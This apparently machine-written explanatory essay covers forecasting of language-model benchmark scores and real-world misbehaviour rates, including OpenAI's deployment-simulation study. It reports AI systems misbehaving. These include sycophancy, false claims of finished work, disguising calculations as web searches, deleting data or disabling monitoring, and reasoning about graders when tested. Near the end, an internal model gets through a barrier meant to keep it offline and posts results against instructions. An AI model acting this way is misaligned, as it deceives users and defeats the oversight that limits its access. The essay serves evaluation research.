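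### Why loss is a poor guide to multiple-choice scores

Multiple-choice tests don't require a chain of correct steps, so they need a different explanation. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed the calculation that converts a model's loss on the correct answer into its accuracy, to see where the link to training compute weakens.

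The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. The first step turns the logarithm into a probability. The second divides that probability by the total for the answers on offer, so that the shares of the four choices add up to 1. The last step marks the question right if the correct answer has the largest share, and wrong otherwise. Here is an invented example with two models and one question:

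| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.91 | 2.81 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Probabilities of the wrong answers | 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.09, 0.03, 0.02 |
| Correct answer's share of the four | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct answer three times as much probability as the smaller model does, but gets the question wrong because the probability of one wrong answer rose even more.

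To see how often this matters, the researchers used five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the score tracked training compute across the models in a family, at each step from log-probability to a right-or-wrong mark. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities left the rank correlations unchanged, because it keeps the models in the same order. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the available answers cut the share of questions above 0.75 to 40%, and marking each question right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

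Predicting accuracy from loss therefore also requires predicting the probability a model gives each wrong answer. This is difficult because, for any given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Predicting their total isn't enough, because accuracy also depends on how that total is split. A model that gives the correct answer 0.4 is right if three wrong answers get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets 0.5.

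The Brier score didn't solve the problem, since it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. It had removed LaMDA's jumps in the earlier work, but here it tracked compute no better than the probability shares it is calculated from, which shows that a smooth measure can still be hard to forecast.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts in probability among the wrong answers don't cancel out when you average over questions, because a shift affects the score only if it changes which answer is most probable. This explains why loss on the correct answer can predict average accuracy poorly, but it doesn't mean average accuracy is unpredictable. Krajewski and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting accuracy directly, since accuracy already includes the effect of the wrong answers.

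### Jumps that remain under finer scoring

Some jumps still appear when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 tasks and plotted the scores against loss instead of compute. Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same scores.

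On eight of the tasks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, GSM8K and a Chinese counterpart of each, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. To check whether this came from all-or-nothing scoring, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart using the probability of the correct answer, and the bend in the score curves remained.

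The threshold also appeared under the Brier score, although that score improved somewhat before it. The early improvement may not mean that the models had learned anything about the questions. On a four-option test, a model that puts full confidence in a random answer has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that knows equally little but gives each option a 25% probability scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident, so the disappearance of LaMDA's jumps is weaker evidence of steady learning than it seems.

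Other developers can't assume the same loss threshold of 2.2 for their models, because loss depends on the text used to measure it and on how a model divides text into tokens. On MMLU, the jump also depends on the test's format. The small models in Bhagia and colleagues' ladder could make progress because they didn't have to pick a letter. The jump is real in that small models can't take the test in its usual form, but it is weaker evidence of when models acquire the knowledge.

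### Luck in training

Almost every scaling curve shows one model at each size, which hides how much the result depends on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of copies of small models at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

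At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some copies solving most of the problems and others almost none. As the models got larger, the share of successful copies rose gradually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful copy scores 90% and a failed one 5%. If 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of copies succeed at four increasing sizes, the average score rises steadily from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. But a researcher who trains one model at each size will probably see a sudden jump from 5% to 90%, and can't know beforehand at which size it will come.

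The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. Some copies also did very well at a size where most copies did not succeed. So a developer who trains one small model and sees it fail can't conclude that models of that size are incapable of the task.

Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so the researchers approximated this with Qwen2.5. They randomly reset part of the model and trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 runs per mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, the copies with 500 million parameters split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it failed to give valid answers, and the other scored 25% or more. With 1.5 billion parameters, every copy scored around 25% or better. Loss also split into two groups. This is good evidence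 that chance can decide whether a small model learns the answer format, but the procedure is quite artificial, and few of the models retained much knowledge to test.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds similar randomness within ordinary training runs. It studies ten Pythia models at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, and links the sudden improvements to when a model learns to attend to the parts of the text that matter for the task.

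A single predicted score can therefore be misleading. If 40% of runs will score 90% and the rest 5%, a forecast of 39% correctly predicts the average but will be far from the score of every run. A better forecast would give the probability that a run succeeds and the score it will get if it does.

### Forecasting a score that hasn't started to rise

When the small models' scores are tiny but not zero, the simplest remedy is to measure them more precisely. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 by letting small models attempt each programming problem many times. In the ten-step example, a model that gets each step right half the time needs about 1,000 attempts for each success, which is practical. With a hundred steps it would need about 10³⁰, so the forecaster has to give partial credit or make the task easier.

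Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, made the task easier for small models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model begins to beat chance at a higher loss, and so earlier in its development, than an ordinary one. More examples move this point earlier still. The researchers measured how the point moved with the number of examples, then extrapolated to estimate where a model with no fine-tuning would begin to beat chance.

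They described the score as flat up to a certain loss and then rising in a straight line:

Score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss, B is the score at chance, A is how fast the score rises, and E is the loss at which it starts to rise. Fine-tuning on D examples moves E according to

E = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are fitted constants. To forecast an ordinary model, they set D to the handful of examples in the prompt.

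They tried this on OpenLLaMA, an open series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which involves judging whether sentences are grammatical. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the smallest model, which scored at or very close to chance on all four tests, and checked the forecasts against the two larger models. On every test, the forecast of E was within 0.1 of the true value.

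They then removed the most advanced checkpoints to test how early the forecast could be made. On MMLU, it still worked with models trained on 4.3 times less compute than the first model to beat chance. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure is a little optimistic because it is based on the earliest successful forecast, and a slightly later one failed.

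Snell and colleagues acknowledge that a factor of four is far short of the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, where the small models could already solve some problems. It may also be less than the step from one generation of models to the next. More recently, van Adrichem and colleagues covered a thousandfold gap on GSM8K by using hints instead of fine-tuning. Ruan and colleagues avoided the problem by predicting scores on tasks with abrupt jumps from other benchmarks on which models had already improved.

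The researchers also made a forecast they couldn't check. APPS is a difficult programming test on which the three Llama 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of the problems. After fine-tuning all three on varying numbers of examples, the researchers estimated that a Llama 2 model would start making progress at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion, but Meta trained it on different data, so its score wouldn't test the forecast.

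The APPS forecast also shows that a tolerance of 0.1 can be loose. The predicted starting point was only 0.15 below the loss of the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, but reaching it would take a model more than four times that size. Even a correct forecast of E gives only the point at which the score begins to rise. Predicting the date would also require knowing when a developer will train a model that good, and what data and methods the developer will use.

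### Forecasting the moment of a jump

A narrower question about timing is whether a developer can tell, partway through a single training run, when an ability will appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this in very small models with forecasts registered in advance.

The ability was induction, which means using earlier text to continue a repeated pattern. If "Marta Kovač" appeared earlier and "Marta" comes up again, a model with induction predicts that "Kovač" will follow. Earlier research had found that models first develop a component that looks back at the previous token, and that induction builds on it. Howe measured this component's strength during training, and forecast that induction would appear a fixed number of steps after that strength crossed a threshold.

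One experiment used 30 two-layer models trained on an artificial language, differing only in random seed. The models acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the early signal appeared a median of 975 steps before that, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The models showed the signal in almost the same order as they acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it was mostly detecting a jump already in progress.

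Howe used half of the 30 models to set a forecast range 300 steps wide, and all 15 of the others acquired the ability within it. The full spread among the 30 models was 1,750 steps. He then applied the rule unchanged to new models in two different settings. It was right for 10 out of 10 in one and 9 out of 10 in the other.

To check for false alarms, he also trained models that couldn't learn induction, either because the text contained no repetition or because the model had only one layer. The rule gave no false alarms in these models. He then designed a language in which looking back at the previous token is useful for other reasons, and the rule gave a false alarm in all 10 models that couldn't learn induction. Requiring an early sign of the behaviour itself as well as the internal signal removed the false alarms.

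Predicting a fixed delay between the signal and the ability also failed, because halving either the learning rate or the number of examples per training update made the delay about 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the signal had appeared. Howe registered a predicted range of 1.11 to 1.36 times, then tested it at a new learning rate, and all 5 models fell within it.

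This second rule covers more situations but is much less precise. For a signal at step 5,500, it gives a range from about 6,100 to 7,500, nearly as wide as the whole spread among the original 30 models. Someone who ignored the signal and predicted the usual range for that setup would do almost as well. The rule is more useful in a new setup, where the usual range is unknown.

The work openly reports several registered predictions that turned out wrong. But it has one author, who kept the registrations in his own public repository and trained the models on one consumer graphics card. In larger public models from three families, the early component again appeared before induction. He couldn't use these models to test the timing of individual runs, because the five Pythia versions he examined all acquired the ability at about the same point.

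Howe's warning would be hard to use on a frontier model. Howe knew which internal component to watch because researchers had already worked out how induction develops, and nobody has done this for most of the abilities that worry people. He could also train dozens of copies to calibrate the warning and dozens more to check for false alarms, while a large developer usually trains its biggest model once. The warning comes only after training has started, so it might help a developer decide when to pause and test a model, but not whether to train it.

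## How well do tests before release predict behaviour after it?

Tests before release can miss problems that appear after it, even though developers can run them on the finished model instead of extrapolating from smaller ones, as they do when predicting benchmark scores. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after testing it in several ways, and had to withdraw it within days.

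The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

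Before release, OpenAI ran the model on stored sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and saw no serious problem. It then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. The only warning came from staff who had spent time talking to the model, some of whom thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

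None of the tests that informed this decision measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. The A/B test was also a weak check on this update, because it counted thumbs-up ratings and one of the changes had rewarded the model during training for replies that received them. OpenAI thinks this change probably made the model more agreeable.

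OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is its testers' impressions.

This is a single case, and the tests failed partly because nobody had written one for the behaviour that went wrong. To find out how well tests predict behaviour in general, someone has to forecast the rates of many behaviours and then count how often each occurs in real use.

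### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues did this in the study that produced the GPT-5.4 forecasts. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Choose users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
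3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't on the list yet.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each behaviour on the list, and have another model label every reply. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, use the same grader on real replies and compare the two rates.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation. The researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

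The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 behaviours involve content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involve misleading the user, for example by claiming to have finished a task or to be working in the background. Forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates. Only the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, because the researchers made the others after those models were released.

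OpenAI staff ran the study on OpenAI's models and private data, with an OpenAI model as the grader. They left out business customers, employees, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out software that uses the models through OpenAI's API, and Codex, its coding agent, except in a separate experiment. The main results are therefore weak evidence of how the models behave on long, unsupervised tasks, where mistakes can do more damage.

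Strictly speaking, the accuracy figures show how well the researchers could predict what their grader would find, because the grader supplies both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses half of all invented facts, it halves both numbers, and the forecast looks just as accurate.

### Will a behaviour become more or less common?

For comparison, the researchers used the difficult prompts from OpenAI's ordinary safety tests. These prompts came from real users and had led earlier models to misbehave, so they should be at least as realistic as prompts written by hand. They cover nine of the 20 behaviours, which gives 27 cases across three releases for checking whether the tests and the simulation each correctly predicted if a behaviour would become more common.

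In 13 of the 27, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The difficult prompts got the direction right in 7 of these (54%), and the simulation in 12 (92%). The simulation was right in five cases where the prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. Here are the results with and without extremist content, which accounts for three of the prompts' six failures:

| Cases | Number | Difficult prompts right | Simulation right |
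|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 13 | 7 | 12 |
| The same, without extremist content | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| All changes, however small | 27 | 16 | 20 |

No model failed any extremism prompt, so the prompts showed no change between releases, and the researchers counted this as a wrong prediction. That's fair, since a test that every model passes can't predict an increase. But the actual changes in extremist content are based on very few cases. GPT-5.1's rate of 2 per 100,000 corresponds to about four replies in a sample of 200,000. If extremism is excluded, the simulation is still ahead, 9 to 7.

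Thirteen cases from one company is a small sample, and the 54% accuracy is poor. Predicting an increase every time would have been right in 8 of the 13 cases, or 62%.

Failure rates on difficult prompts can rise while failure rates in real use fall. For help with violent wrongdoing, the rate on difficult prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. The simulation correctly showed a fall. A new model can do worse on prompts that earlier models failed and still do better on the requests people usually make.

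Difficult prompts are even less useful for predicting how common a behaviour will be. GPT-5.4 produced harassment on 21% of the relevant prompts but in only 0.063% of real replies, a ratio of about 330. For sexual content the ratio was about 60, so no single conversion works for both. Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a separate conversion for each behaviour, using the three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, and the conversion predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation predicted 12.0.

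The simulation gave the better forecast for six of the nine behaviours. The researchers don't treat this as confirmation of their registered hypothesis, because they corrected a mistake in the conversions after seeing the outcomes.

These results suggest that ordinary safety tests of this kind forecast behaviour rates poorly, and that a test resembling real use does better. Difficult prompts are still useful for finding out what happens in rare, serious situations, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that failure rates on them don't represent average traffic.

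Simulation is weak at detecting rare behaviours. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, replaying a million conversations gives only about a 10% chance of seeing it.

### How close were the predicted rates?

Across all 60 pairs, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates. But a forecaster who knows roughly how common each behaviour is will get a high correlation without knowing anything about the new model, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. For example, GPT-5.4 concealed its uncertainty in about 250 of every 100,000 replies and gave unsafe help with self-harm in about 4.

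For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the actual rates on the same scale, while forecasting no change from GPT-5.2's rates gives a correlation of 0.87. The median error is roughly a factor of 1.5 for both.

The researchers had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the forecast of no change, and the results did not support it. Their main score measures how surprising the actual counts would be if the forecast were right. Simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. These six show how mixed the results were (rates are per 100,000 replies):

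| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Simulation |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | No change |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | No change |
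| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | No change |

The average depends heavily on a few behaviours, because the score gives more weight to common ones. Simulation gained the most on lying about tools and lost the most on fabricated facts. Leaving out fabricated facts would have reversed the overall result. OpenAI has since said that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than the others, which is some reason to distrust that category. But the researchers chose the 20 behaviours in advance, so they can't drop one because it went badly. The mistake that had made their method look better was entering GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

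Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better on the behaviours where prediction matters most, those whose rates changed substantially. It beat the "no change" prediction on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the other 9. But "no change" is bound to do badly on behaviours chosen because they changed, and nobody can identify those behaviours before release.

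A developer can see before release where the simulation predicts a large change. For eight behaviours, its forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecast was closer than GPT-5.2's rate to GPT-5.4's actual rate on four of these behaviours and further away on the other four. A developer who saw a large predicted change therefore had little reason to trust the forecast over GPT-5.2's rate.

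Emotional reliance is one of the listed behaviours most similar to what went wrong with GPT-4o. The simulation predicted that its rate would fall slightly from GPT-5.2's, but it rose to about two and a half times that rate. So a developer can miss a substantial increase in a behaviour even with a grader for it and realistic test conversations.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking, where the model presents sums as web searches, first appeared in GPT-5.1. It was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. Their automated audit later found it in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so the audit could have warned OpenAI before the real release. However, finding one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence of how many others the audit would catch.

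Finding a behaviour is easier than estimating its rate. For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate of calculator hacking was 21 times too low, while a forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about 3. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method at present.

A forecast like this can go wrong because the simulated conditions differ from the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, after its release. Any difference between this replay and the actual rate must come from the simulated conditions or from chance, because the model and the users are the same. The total error is then a product:

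forecast / actual = (replay / actual) × (forecast / replay)

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of the simulated conditions, and the second the effect of using older conversations. In an invented example, the actual rate is 40, the replay gives 20 and the forecast is 30. The simulated conditions halve the rate and the older conversations raise it by half. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is 25% too low, which is a smaller error than either one alone.

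The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from the simulated conditions. If the simulation had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating replies through a different system from the one that serves real users, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict how people will use a new model.

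Comparing two simulations can reduce the problem, because a bias that affects both models equally cancels out. The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its actual rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. For non-violent wrongdoing, however, the same correction makes the forecast worse, changing it from an almost perfect 12.0 to 8.0.

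Changes in how people used ChatGPT caused less of the error than the researchers had expected, but the actual rate of a typical behaviour still varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between one model and the next. Some of this weekly variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments, such as updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions. Williams and colleagues used conversations from a long period and now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

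The GPT-5 releases were also quite similar to one another. A model that can do much more than its predecessor may attract different requests, and these results can't show how well the method would work for such a model.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests to network services hundreds of times in one task, and those files and services will have changed by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would be dangerous because the model could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

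The researchers instead had another model make up each tool's response. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model:

- the original conversation, including what the tools had returned;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results;
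- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

The researchers then showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing, when it had all four kinds of help. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulation and the judge against each other, so a different judge might notice more. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which used a newer model as the judge, the judge chose the simulated continuation 42% of the time.

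The GPT-5.6 card also allows a rough check of a forecast of agents' behaviour against real use. Before release, OpenAI simulated employees' coding tasks and found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring systems. When employees used the new model, OpenAI's monitoring showed increases "of similar magnitude". But the card doesn't give the observed rates, and some of the simulated tasks came from employees' use of an earlier version of the same model.

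### Which tests look like tests?

Models can often tell a test from real use, and may behave differently when they do. Williams and colleagues measured how much harder tests are to recognise when they replay real conversations. They asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of those simulated by replaying real ones.

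The ordinary tests included public and private ones, and measured both ability and misbehaviour. They were usually recognisable as tests from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people doing schoolwork or trying out what the model could do.

A model that recognises a test when asked may not mention it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. In tests for misbehaviour, that reasoning included a statement that the model was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as intended) in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Reasoning about graders or oversight appeared in 62% to 76% of those tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. The simulated rates were within a factor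 of 2.6 of the real ones on every measure.

This is probably the clearest advantage of simulation in the study. The gap between ordinary tests and real use is too large for measurement error to plausibly explain. But the researchers did not show that the forecasts improved because replayed conversations look less like a test, since these conversations also cover a more typical range of requests.

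The advantage may also be shrinking, at least for agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Several different models produced those records, so part of the difference between 9.6% and 0.76% may come from Astra making remarks about being tested more often than those models do. Unexpected events such as tool errors can also prompt these remarks in real use, according to a reply under Williams and colleagues' online summary.

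Astra's actions drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in this simulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol's drew 73. When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model had written that it might be in a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. Written awareness of testing therefore doesn't seem to explain Astra's better result, although a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

### Public conversations as a substitute

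Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with three GPT-5 models. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time.

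*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on conversations from WildChat, and the results were surprisingly good for such old data. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in real use, although the models in the original conversations had never done it. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll also worked on the main study.

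The errors still varied a lot. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with actual rates on a logarithmic scale, and the range containing 95% of them included errors of up to a factor of about 11. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning, which makes it harder to tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misleading and similar behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled it for concealed uncertainty.

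WildChat works worst for behaviours related to tools and long tasks, which are rare in its conversations. Sheahan and Carroll say that errors on six such behaviours were about 37 times as large as on the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average of 3.6 times, which covers a group made up mostly of these six. Errors on the six are probably larger, but it is unclear by how much.

They also used 10,000 WildChat conversations to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. The two methods ranked the 11 in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday conversations may reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, or that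 Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts. We can't tell which explanation is right from the agreement between the two tests, and the comparison includes no observed rates for other companies' models.

### Checks since the study

OpenAI now uses these forecasts regularly, but it has published few further checks of them. In April 2026, it released simulated rates for GPT-5.5 and called the method experimental, with "sometimes significant biases". By July, it had changed its software so much that it could no longer compare those forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's actual rates. OpenAI did replay GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, and the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misleading and similar behaviour. This shows that the simulated conditions had become fairly realistic, but it doesn't test a forecast because the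 model had already been released.

No independent group appears to have repeated the study, and no other developer appears to have published comparable predicted and observed rates. Anthropic, which reports how often its models mislead users in tests, says on its Transparency Hub that the scores are "most useful for comparing models with each other". The UK's AI Security Institute has done the most similar outside work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took records of the institute's own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran the same tasks in a test environment to find out whether models could tell the difference. It did not try to forecast how often they would misbehave.

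Other companies may well make such comparisons privately. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), people who build safety tests in industry said they relied on records of real use, user feedback and deliberate attempts to make models fail. They said they did not use published benchmarks for important decisions.

Real use can also expose behaviour that existing tests did not cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work unattended for very long periods. During one task, its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the public benchmark it was working on required results to be posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier meant to keep it off the internet, then posted its results on GitHub. Replaying tasks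 from earlier models might not have revealed this, because those models usually gave up at such barriers. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on this and other incidents, and restored limited access under closer monitoring.

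## Which conditions does score forecasting meet that behaviour forecasting lacks?

Forecasting new results from existing ones is much easier when the measurement stays the same, the old cases resemble the new ones, the outcome is common, the outcome changes steadily with something the forecaster knows in advance, and people check past forecasts against what happened. Benchmark scores don't always meet these five conditions, but they come closer than behaviour rates, which miss some of the conditions by much more than others.

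### The same measurement

A benchmark has fixed items and a fixed scoring rule, and whoever runs the test chooses the prompt. A forecaster can therefore give a large model exactly the same test as the small ones. A released model, however, runs inside a product. The developer gives it standing instructions and tools and sometimes changes them, and users type whatever they want.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write this as a formula:

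B = f(M, S, C)

B is the deployed system's behaviour. M is the model's weights, the numbers set by training. S is the scaffolding, meaning everything the developer builds around the model, such as its instructions, memory and tools. C is the context, including who uses the system, for what, and under whose supervision.

Suppose two clinics use the same model, and a patient at each asks whether two drugs are safe together. The first clinic passes the question straight to the model and shows its first answer. The second makes the model ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Because the weights are identical, testing the weights alone cannot show which behaviour a patient will get.

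The argument is mathematically correct but almost trivial, since nobody can work out a function of three variables from only one of them. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't apply if S and C are fixed or make no difference, though they think neither is usually true in real use. Benchmark scores also depend on S and C, and score forecasts work because testers hold both fixed. Behaviour could therefore still be predictable, but a forecaster has to account for S and C somehow, for example by sampling real conversations, as deployment simulation does.

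How much scaffolding matters is something researchers can test. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. Two outside coders, who didn't know which instructions the model had been given, scored how well each response helped the user check it, from 0 to 2. These are the averages for the 12 questions that left out information the model needed:

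| Model | Plain chatbot | Told to help the user check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The new instructions raised Claude's score to the maximum but left GPT-4o's unchanged. (Llama's apparent fall could be chance.) A forecaster therefore couldn't measure the increase in one model and add it to the forecasts for the others. But this was a small test, and the intervention was unusually direct because the instructions told the models to do exactly what the coders were scoring. Most changes to a product's instructions probably have less effect on any given behaviour.

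*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a much larger study, suggests the same. It analyses 60,112 scored responses and finds that scaffolding has a small effect on average, far smaller than that of the choice of benchmark. Some effects are very large, though. Changing the scaffolding moved one DeepSeek model's safety score on TruthfulQA by as much as 47.5 percentage points. A developer therefore can't assume the effect will be small for its own model without testing that model in its own product.

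Scores on agent benchmarks have the same weakness. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for three models on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent deals with a simulated customer. GPT-4o solved between 40% and 67% of the tasks, depending on which of the benchmark's four standard scaffolds it ran in. Some of that range is probably noise, because the sample is very small and repeating one of the other models' runs with nothing changed moved its score by two tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise finds that model rankings are less reliable than they look when people attribute the combined performance of model and scaffold to the model alone. A score forecaster can still keep the scaffold fixed, but someone forecasting behaviour in a product can't stop the product from changing.

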